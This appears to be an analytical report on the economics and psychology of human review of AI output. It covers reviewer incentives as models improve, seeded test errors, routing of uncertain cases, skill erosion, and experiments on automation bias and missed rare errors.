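Even a reviewer who judges an AI's reliability accurately may suddenly stop checking its work as it improves. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who must choose their effort before they know whether the AI has done its job. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, doing all of it takes a worker effort equivalent to 0.3, and the AI either does all of it or fails completely. At 70% reliability, the worker does the whole task, so it always gets done. At 71%, the worker does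 nothing, and the task gets done 71% of the time. The worker gains 0.01 per task from switching, while output falls by 29%. Output falls because the worker can't see whether the AI has failed before deciding what to do. If the worker could, the task would always get done. Conflict over pay is not the cause, because the worker's choice counts the full value of the output.

### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

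An employer might try to restore effort by paying reviewers for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, an employer may prefer a less reliable AI because a more reliable one is harder and more expensive to monitor.

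*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents the argument in a form close to the running example. A reviewer's effort, e, runs from 0 to 1 and determines d, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. In the simplest version, d = e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2, which can be read as dollars per case, so half effort costs 12.5 cents.

Suppose the firm pays a reward, R, for each case that ends up correct. The chance of a correct result is 1 − p + p × e, so a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of R × p. The reviewer adds effort until this equals its extra cost, which is e. The reward needed for a given effort is therefore

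R = e / p

To keep the reviewer's effort at 0.5, the firm must pay $25 per correct case when the model's error rate is 2%, and $100 when it is 0.5%. Nearly all of that pays for answers the model got right by itself. At $100 per correct case, a reviewer who never looks earns an average of $99.50 per case, and one who works at half effort earns $99.75. The firm must offer the full $100 to create that 25-cent difference, although half effort at this error rate prevents only $1.25 of harm per case.

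Yin and colleagues generalize this calculation in the first of two theorems. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers care only about their average pay, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking only a random sample of cases doesn't help, because the model gets nearly all the sampled cases right too.

Their second theorem covers any pay rule based on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target and pay that depends on agreement with other reviewers. The lower bound on pay then grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it still has no upper limit but rises much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, 1/p quadruples but its logarithm rises by only about 35%.

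The second theorem matters less in practice than it might seem, because its proof requires a single pay rule that works at every possible error rate. A firm that knows its model's error rate can design a cheaper rule. With the 0.5% model, it could group cases into batches of 200 and pay a bonus of about $165 only when all 200 results are correct. The reviewer's best choice is again half effort, which earns the bonus about 61% of the time. This costs the firm around 50 cents per case rather than $99.75.

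The batch rule has problems too. The firm must find out whether all 200 results were right, which could mean paying for a second review of every case. A reviewer who works as hard as the firm wants still gets no bonus for about two batches in five. The batches also have to grow as the model improves, to 2,000 cases at an error rate of 0.05%. And if the firm is wrong about p, it will set the wrong bonus.

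A fine of $100 for each missed error would create the same incentive as a $100 reward and cost the firm far less. Yin and colleagues exclude fines by assuming pay for a case can't be negative. If the reviewer earned $4 a case, one fine would equal the pay for 25 cases.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which published a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, the paradox could lead a rational firm to do one of three things even when people and AI working together would produce the best results:

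- limit or delay its use of advanced AI
- rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures
- choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged

A firm that relies entirely on the AI looks just like one that stopped checking because its model fell below the threshold. Under the threshold argument, attentive review is no longer worth its cost, whereas under the contracting paradox it may still be worth having, but the firm can't get it at a reasonable price.

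The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative also suggests reducing the price by using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 4,500 of the 0.5% model's 5,000 errors fall in 100,000 cases that the firm can identify in advance, such as those with handwritten documents. The error rate in that group is 4.5%, so the reward needed for half effort falls from $100 to about $11 per correct case. Reviewing only that group would cost $400,000 a year. At the original 60% detection rate, reviewers would catch 2,700 errors and prevent $1.35 million of harm. Two models with the same average error rate can therefore need very different amounts of review.

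### Seeded test errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to make sure reviewers regularly encounter errors. The firm places known errors among the real cases and pays reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Yin and colleagues call these cases sentinels, but this section uses the term seeded test errors.

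If a share s of cases is seeded and catching one earns a bonus, a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of s × bonus. With the same effort cost as before,

e = s × bonus

A 5% seeding rate and a $10 bonus keep effort at 0.5. The model's error rate, p, doesn't appear in the formula, so effort is the same whether p is 2%, 0.5% or close to zero. Reviewers can't tell seeded cases from real ones, so they have to look at both equally carefully. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 25 cents per case.

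The seeded cases must contain errors. Data-labeling companies already test their workers with "gold" questions, whose answers the companies know. But if the AI suggests answers and is right 99.5% of the time, a worker who accepts every suggestion will pass 99.5% of the tests. Yin and colleagues therefore treat ordinary gold questions as a form of accuracy-based pay, which their theorems cover.

For the firm in the running example, a 5% seeding rate means about 50,000 seeded cases a year. Reviewing them at $4 each costs $200,000, and the bonuses cost about $250,000. Together, these add 11% to the review budget. With the 2% model, half effort catches 10,000 real errors and prevents $5 million of harm for a total cost of $4.45 million. With the 0.5% model, the same effort prevents only $1.25 million of harm. Seeding can keep reviewers attentive, but the firm would still save money by not reviewing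 the better model's cases.

The firm could also seed fewer cases and pay a larger bonus for each. A 1% rate with a $50 bonus produces the same effort at the same average cost if reviewers care only about their average pay. If they dislike uncertain income, rare large bonuses motivate them less than frequent small ones, and the firm has to pay more to get the same effort.

Seeding errors is useful even without a bonus because it lets the firm measure the detection rate. Random audits of a good model find too few errors for the firm to learn much about the reviewers. If the firm seeds 1,000 errors and reviewers catch 600, it knows their detection rate for errors of that kind is within about three percentage points of 60%.

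Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations where a firm pays people to label data for a statistical estimate. On survey data about approval of US presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, the method reached the same precision as the comparison methods for about 80% less money. But the simulated workers followed the effort formula, so the savings don't show that real reviewers would respond to the bonuses this way.

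### The difficulty of making realistic errors

A firm can make seeded errors in two ways. It can alter a correct AI output, for example by changing a label or a sentence, or it can reuse the AI's past mistakes that people corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble the model's real mistakes. If the change is too small, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept it, and if it is too large, anyone will notice it. If making each one convincing took 15 minutes at $40 an hour, 50,000 seeded errors a year would cost another $500,000.

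Past mistakes make realistic seeded cases, but a better model produces fewer of them. Reviewers working at half effort would catch 2,500 of the 0.5% model's errors a year, so the firm would have to use each one 20 times to fill 50,000 seeded cases, and reviewers would start to recognize them. Most of the collection would also be errors that somebody had caught, which are likely to be the easier ones to spot. Errors saved from the old model would add to the supply, though the new model may fail in different ways.

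Reviewers who learn to spot seeded errors have less reason to look at anything else. Yin and colleagues show that reviewers' effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely they think it is that the case is seeded. If they estimate a 4% chance rather than 5%, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, though the paper's method still did better than the alternatives in simulations. If reviewers can always identify seeded cases, their effort on ordinary cases falls to zero.

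Yin and colleagues consider this less of a problem when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading. A seeded error that is unusually easy to fix still serves its purpose if the reviewer has to read the whole text to find it.

Partial recognition can also make the firm's records misleading. Suppose a reviewer recognizes four out of five seeded errors at a glance. Any case the reviewer doesn't recognize then has only about a 1% chance of being seeded, so the reviewer's effort on it drops to about 0.1. The firm would record that the reviewer caught 82% of the seeded errors, but the reviewer would be catching only about 10% of the real ones.

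## The case that better models call for more oversight

A firm that gets a better model usually gives it more cases and more important ones. The firm may also learn which answers to doubt, and its staff lose practice at doing the work themselves. Each of these changes can be a reason to spend more on people as p falls, but only under certain conditions.

### More cases and higher stakes

One more percentage point of detection is worth 0.01 × N × p × L a year. When the model improves, this value rises only if N × L grows by a larger factor than p shrinks:

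(new N × L) / (old N × L) > (old p) / (new p)

In the running example, p falls from 2% to 0.5%, so the right-hand side is 4. A fourfold rise in volume, to 4 million cases, therefore offsets the better model. The extra point was worth $100,000 with the old model. With the new one, it is worth $75,000 at 3 million cases and $125,000 at 5 million.

AI usage can grow quickly without giving people more errors to catch. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers then approve it. If the total amount of code stayed the same, the amount written by AI rose by half, so engineers would face more AI errors than before only if the error rate fell by less than a third.

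Reviewing each case the 0.5% model handles costs more than it saves, whatever the volume. Higher volume makes oversight more worthwhile only where the cost of oversight doesn't grow with it. For example, rules that stop one error in a hundred might take $60,000 worth of an engineer's time to write. They would save $25,000 at 1 million cases, which is less than they cost, and $100,000 at 4 million.

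A review is worth more when an error would do more harm. With the 0.5% model, a review pays for itself once an error does more than $1,333 of harm. But a firm can review its high-stakes cases without reviewing the rest. Suppose the better model lets the firm take on 100,000 new cases in which an error does $5,000 of harm. Reviewing them costs $400,000 and prevents $1.5 million of harm, so it is worthwhile. The firm can still leave its million older cases unchecked, which cuts its review budget from $4 million to $400,000. It would spend $4 million again only if it had a million of these high-stakes cases.

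### Sending uncertain cases to people

The last section's firm could pick out its riskiest cases in advance, such as those with handwritten documents. A model can also do the sorting, by flagging the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 0.5% model flags 10% of its cases, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among flagged cases is

0.5% × 80% / 10% = 4%

Flagged cases have a 4% error rate, well above the 1.33% at which checking breaks even. Reviewing all 100,000 of them costs $400,000 and prevents $1.2 million of harm. If the flags keep identifying errors equally well, reviewing flagged cases pays until the model's overall error rate drops below about 0.17%.

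Targeting therefore keeps some checking worthwhile for longer, but with about six reviewers instead of 63. With targeting, a better model raises the value of each check only if its flags improve faster than its error rate falls. If the old model's flags were useless, a flagged case had the same 2% error rate as any other, and reviewing it prevented $6 of harm, compared with $12 under the new model. If the old model's flags were already as good as the new one's, its flagged cases had a 16% error rate, and the value of reviewing one has fallen from $48 to $12.

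In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a method for deciding which cases should go to people and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability, x, that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The only other quantity they needed was V(x), the chance that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. A case should go to a person when V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right.

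To measure V(x), they had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. People earned a bonus of 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20 that rose with accuracy. When the AI estimated a 50% chance that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with the AI's estimates.

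In a second experiment, new participants judged statements under five policies. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, every case | No | 68.9% |
| People, every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| People, every case | Only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone, every case | No people involved | 73.3% |
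| AI if confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Routing some cases to people beat using the AI alone by 1.6 points, but having people decide every case made the results worse. Showing people the AI's estimates on their cases added almost nothing, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases to route.

Agarwal and colleagues then used their measurements to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. Sol alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy sends 13.9% of cases to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and the predicted gain over the AI alone falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This works out to about three extra correct answers per hundred cases sent to people, instead of five. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would drop to 83.0%.

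This is evidence that model quality and human oversight are substitutes, even with good routing, because people receive fewer cases and each case benefits less from their attention. But the participants were members of the public, and trained fact-checkers might keep more of their advantage. The prediction also assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so a gain of 0.4 points is hard to interpret.

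Routing by confidence also misses errors the model makes confidently. In the running example, 1,000 errors a year fall among the 900,000 unflagged cases, which nobody reviews. If an update made the model confidently wrong more often, the flagged cases might show no change, so the firm would also have to sample unflagged cases to find out.

A firm with many AI-assisted tasks must decide how to divide its checks among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study one with a fixed budget for collecting human answers, which it uses to correct AI estimates such as average customer ratings. If the firm knows how difficult each task is, the best number of human answers for a task is proportional to

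√(importance × difficulty / cost per answer)

Difficulty here means how much human answers still vary after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions. A task that is four times as difficult gets twice as many answers. Firms usually don't know the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them as answers come in. It next chooses the task where one more answer could reduce the error most per dollar, favoring tasks whose difficulty is still uncertain.

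In simulations, Ye and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The savings are largest when tasks differ a lot in importance, difficulty and cost. Ye and colleagues take the budget as given, so their results can't show whether a firm with a better model should spend more. Their method is also designed to produce accurate averages rather than to catch individual mistakes.

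### Proving that errors are rare

A firm that wants to know its model's error rate has to check some cases, and low error rates take more checks to prove. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a model's error rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 checks without an error, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. Demonstrating a tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore takes ten times as many checks.

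In practice, the firm usually needs more checks than this. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, it needs 1,000 clean checks instead of 600, and 10,000 instead of 6,000. Even with a perfect reviewer, finding a single error raises the requirement from 600 checks to about 950. A model must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true error rate of 0.1% would get through 600 perfect checks without an error only 55% of the time. The firm may have to start again after each major update to the model.

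Even so, these checks are cheap compared with reviewing every case. Ten thousand of them cost $40,000, or 1% of the firm's old review budget, and the number needed doesn't depend on volume. The firm also doesn't have to prove that p is below 0.05% before it stops reviewing. It only has to show that p is below its checking threshold, c / (d × L). With a detection rate of d, this takes

3 / (d × threshold) = 3L / c

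clean checks. Since each costs c, the total comes to about 3L, or three times the harm done by one error. In the running example, that is 375 checks and $1,500.

This result doesn't depend on the error rate, so a better model makes it cheaper to decide whether to stop checking, because a clean run becomes more likely. The cost depends on how much harm an error does. If one error did $1.3 million of harm, the firm would need about a million clean checks, as many as it used to make in a year. The sample-size argument is therefore strongest for firms that use better models on more dangerous work, or whose customers or regulators demand proof of a very low error rate.

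### Keeping people able to do the work

People who work alongside a model may also have to take over when it fails, and they can lose the skill to do so. Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much of the work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. The worker learns by staying involved and by practicing when the AI fails, and loses skill when the AI does the work. In each period, these two effects change the worker's skill by

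learning = φ × h × π × (1 − π) × gap

erosion = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − π) × gap

Here h is the share of the work that goes through the worker, π is the chance that the AI fails, and the gap is the difference between the AI's output and the worker's. φ and γ are the speeds of learning and erosion. The worker's skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens when

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the failure rate π falls, the share of cases that people must handle themselves to keep their skill, h, rises toward 100%. Bauer (2026) calls this the reliability paradox in *The Institutional Window*. With Bauer's values for software development (φ = 0.6, γ = 0.55 and π = 30%), developers must handle 75% of cases themselves. That share would be 90% at a failure rate of 10%, and 98% at 2%. For radiology, where Bauer puts the failure rate at 10%, the share is 92%.

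Bauer chose these values to roughly fit published evidence rather than estimating them, and the evidence on erosion is disputed. One study found that after experienced doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without it. As Bauer notes, other researchers have questioned whether AI caused the fall, and the study's authors later issued a correction.

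The formula also assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the share for radiology falls from 92% to 67%, and lowering the failure rate from 10% to 1% raises the share only to 69%. If they learn equally from both, the paradox disappears.

The failure rate π also differs from the error rate p. In the model, everyone knows when the AI has failed, because the worker has to do the task. Errors that go unnoticed give workers no practice. An AI system could therefore make fewer hidden errors while people still step in just as often, and the formula would then require no extra practice.

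A more basic objection to the formula, which gives the practice needed to keep a skill, is that the skill may not be worth keeping. Singh and colleagues find that when workers can't move to another employer, a firm that expects the AI to become more reliable involves its workers less, or at least no more, because it will need them less often. In one of their numerical examples, the AI's output is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm wants its workers to reach a skill of about 0.25 if it expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period, but only about 0.08 if it expects 30%. The drop is steep partly because wages in the example rise almost in proportion to skill.

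Competition for workers can change this. If firms pay the same wages, workers prefer jobs that build their skills, because those skills raise their future pay. A more capable AI gives workers more to learn from, so firms keep them more involved to attract them. AI capability and human involvement are then true complements, though the effect comes from what the AI produces when it works. Greater reliability can still raise or lower involvement.

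The required share applies to each worker's own cases, so a firm can maintain the skill in a small group. Five people working full time at $40 an hour would cost the firm in the running example $320,000 a year, even if they did every case by hand. Whether five people are enough depends on how many cases the firm would have to take over at once.

Firms may also be able to let a skill lapse and rebuild it later. In the model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), the speed of skill erosion determines how easily a population becomes dependent on AI, but whether it can return from that dependence is determined by how fast people relearn the skill. A firm whose staff could relearn the work in a few weeks would have less reason to pay for constant practice, if it could wait that long when the AI failed.

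### Making reviewers more productive

Better AI can also improve checking, for example by finding the source for each claim or marking the sentence most likely to be wrong. A tool that raises d or lowers c lowers the checking threshold, so it can make checking worthwhile again. If a tool cut each review from six minutes to 90 seconds without lowering the detection rate, a review would cost $1 and prevent $1.50 of harm with the 0.5% model. The firm would have reason to check every case again, for $1 million a year.

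But the tool is worth more with a worse model. A $1 review prevents $6 of harm with the 2% model, for a net gain of $5, compared with 50 cents for the 0.5% model. Even a free and perfect review would gain only $2.50 per case with the 0.5% model. A tool can keep checks worth their cost, but each check still prevents less harm as the model improves. If the tool uses the same model it is checking, it may miss that model's errors, which would lower d.

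Adding people can also make results worse. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated a firm that gives tasks to people, to machines or to both together. Each attempt gets a performance score between 0 and 1. The firm earns a margin on the output and pays a penalty if performance is too low. Using both has the lowest margin in almost every setting because the firm pays for both. Their joint performance can take three forms:

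- the average of the two scores, with no improvement from working together
- the average multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2
- the better of the two scores multiplied by such a factor

A simplified example with values from Zanardelli's ranges shows why the form matters. Assume that output equals performance and the improvement factor is 1.5. The margins are 0.5 for the person, 0.8 for the machine and 0.3 for both. When performance is 0.7 or lower, the penalty is half the gap between performance and a perfect score.

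| Who does the task | Performance | Value of output | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Machine | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Both, simple average | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Both, better score × 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

Zanardelli simulated 86.4 million tasks. For difficult tasks, having people and machines work together was the best option when they improved each other's results. Without that improvement, it was the worst option, and its average net value was negative. When errors were expensive, people and machines that improved each other's results remained the best option for difficult tasks, even after Zanardelli made the machines better than people at them. For easy and moderately difficult tasks, full automation was usually the best option.

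The simulation results follow from their assumptions, and the averaging rule is unfavorable to reviewers. If accuracy with review is the average of the AI's and the reviewer's, it can never exceed the better of the two. A backup reviewer who only corrects real errors would never lower accuracy, though the review may cost more than it saves. The fact-checking experiment falls between these assumptions. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time and people without its help 68.9%, for an average of 71.1%. People who saw its estimates and decided every case were right 72.3% of the time, above the average but below GPT-4o alone. Adding people improved on GPT-4o's accuracy only when the AI still decided the cases it was confident about.

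## Experiments on whether people still catch rare errors

The argument for checking less treats d, the share of errors reviewers catch, as constant when the model improves. If reviewers' attention slips and d drops from 60% to 30%, the checking threshold doubles to 2.67%, so a firm that knew about the drop would stop checking sooner.

A firm with the 2% model that didn't know d had fallen would keep paying for reviews that cost more than they save. Its customers would be better off, because harm is $7 per case with inattentive reviewers and $10 with none. The firm could also try to restore attention. If seeded test errors brought d back to 60% for about 50 cents a case, a review would cost $4.50 and prevent $6 of harm, and reviews would be worthwhile at any error rate above 1.5%. The choice between dismissing reviewers and keeping them alert therefore depends on how far d falls and what raises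 it again.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known field experiment is in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform for an hour each, at their usual rates (about $40 on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and so knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

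Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the true answer. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results cover the other 32 applications, which came without feedback, and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure how much they looked at as well as how long they took.

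| AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, counting confidence | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with none. The worse AI made people work harder than they would have alone, but the better one didn't noticeably reduce their effort. The difference in clicks between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

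The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better by about 0.2 points on the score that counts confidence, but that result is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but with recruiters involved, accuracy fell to 74%. This suggests that the recruiters were too ready to interfere. Collins also points out that, besides giving different numbers, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have caused part of the effect. Collins expects the result on time to hold up better than the result on accuracy.

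The table also gives a rough estimate of d, the detection rate. In 100 applications, the 85% AI made 15 errors. Its users rejected 26 recommendations and finished with 74 correct decisions, so they fixed about 8 errors and overturned about 18 correct recommendations, a detection rate of about 52%. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives about 95%, with 23 correct recommendations overturned. A 95% rate is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the size of the drop is doubtful. If the direction is right, recruiters with the better AI caught a smaller share of its errors but also overturned fewer of its correct recommendations.

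The effect of AI help varied with recruiters' experience. Among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in the field, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points, the 85% AI by 1.0 and the perfect AI by 10.9. Among the others, the gains were 0.4, 2.5 and 16.8 points. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps with a weak AI and hurts with a perfect one. The groups are small, however, and the gaps between the two imperfect AIs are small relative to their margins of error.

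The experiment is weak evidence about a model with a 2% error rate, since even its better AI was wrong 15% of the time. The recruiters were freelancers doing a one-off task and had to guess a single skill from a short application. Their extra care also may not have lasted. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than the no-AI group in the first half of the main task and 7.8 seconds longer in the second half, although their accuracy held steady.

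### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity by having people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In this report's notation, d fell from 93% to 70% with no change in the people or the images.

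*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had seen one, so they missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from anything else didn't measurably change. People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they looked at fewer objects in each image.

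The jump in the miss rate from 7% to 30% came from comparing rare targets with very common ones. Errors are already rare for a reviewer of a model with a 2% error rate, so the same jump shouldn't be expected when a firm's model improves from 2% to 0.5%. If misses rose in proportion to the percentage-point drop in targets, the better model would add less than one point to the 2005 miss rate. If they rose by the same amount each time targets became half as common, it would add about eight points. Neither increase comes close to halving d. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly proportional relationship, but most of their rare-target conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%.

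The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. Most reviewers of AI output rarely learn whether a particular decision was right, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. The meta-analysis may also overstate the effect, because small studies reported the largest effects, which is a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

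### Bonuses, bursts and test images

Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting long stretches when targets were rare with short bursts when they were common and people got feedback. People seem to keep expecting frequent targets in the next stretch, and they also raise more false alarms.

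False alarms could cancel the benefit of raising d for a firm with a very good model. With the 0.5% model, raising d from 30% to 60% would prevent $750,000 of harm a year, but reviewers would undo that gain if they also began to overturn an additional one in about 660 correct answers.

Money helps people catch rare targets somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal rather than equal, but target frequency still affected them more than reward did. Misleading people also works. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which observers were told that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, which made them more willing to report targets. An employer that did this would be lying to its reviewers about their work, and they might find out.

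Airport security uses a more honest version. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener stops the bag, and then reveals that it was a test. Paid staff work with this seeding method, described earlier, every day. It makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback on the test images, without constantly telling them that ordinary bags are harmless.

Laboratory results give some reason to doubt that a low seeding rate is enough. If the firm in the running example seeds 5% of its cases, real and seeded errors together make up about 5.5% of what reviewers see with the 0.5% model. Many experiments still found the low-prevalence effect with targets that rare. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases led to no more detections than having two people screen each image. That is a demanding comparison,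 though, because a second review of every case would cost the firm another $4, about eight times as much as seeding.

### Readers who see a wrong suggestion

An AI suggestion can also mislead a reviewer who is looking carefully. The clearest early evidence is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

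| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to a detection rate, and even for very experienced readers it is below the 60% in the running example. But the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and didn't vary how often the suggestions were wrong. The study shows that wrong advice strongly influences readers, but not whether its influence grows as it becomes rarer.

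A smaller study of brain scans found the same pattern with experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both cases.

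In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians checked language-model drafts of messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors the researchers planted. This is about half the detection rate in the running example.

### Language models, pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School tested whether pay and feedback make people more critical of a chatbot. In three experiments published in 2026, 1,372 people solved short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Most could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the wrong answer about half the time.

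In the first experiment, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it accepted about four out of five of its wrong answers, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted more of its correct answers, so they weren't simply more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

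It also can't show whether the same treatment would help with a very good model. People quickly learn from feedback to check an AI that gets half its answers wrong. But if only one answer in 200 is wrong, feedback nearly always confirms that the AI was right, and research on visual search suggests that this makes people less likely to object.

Bonuses alone had less effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). A bonus for accuracy didn't raise human raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and it didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI. But it raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61% to 67% on the items the model had got wrong, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Those are the items where a backup reviewer is useful, so an average across all items can hide the effect that matters to the firm.

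Some experiments have found little or no loss of care. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-made annotations of emissions tables. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how they handled the next seven, though people who liked AI more left more errors uncorrected. Three screens may be too few to create complacency, but the result counts against the idea that a good first impression is enough to make people less careful.

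In the fact-checking experiment from the last section, people spent less time when the AI was confident, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made the participants' own judgments only slightly less precise. More informative AI estimates still helped people decide, unlike in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The task may explain the difference. A fact-checker who looks up a statement may find the answer within seconds, so a shorter search loses little, whereas a recruiter has to weigh several weak clues.

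### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. In the two medical imaging studies, however, experience gave some protection against wrong AI suggestions, probably because experienced readers had firmer opinions of their own.

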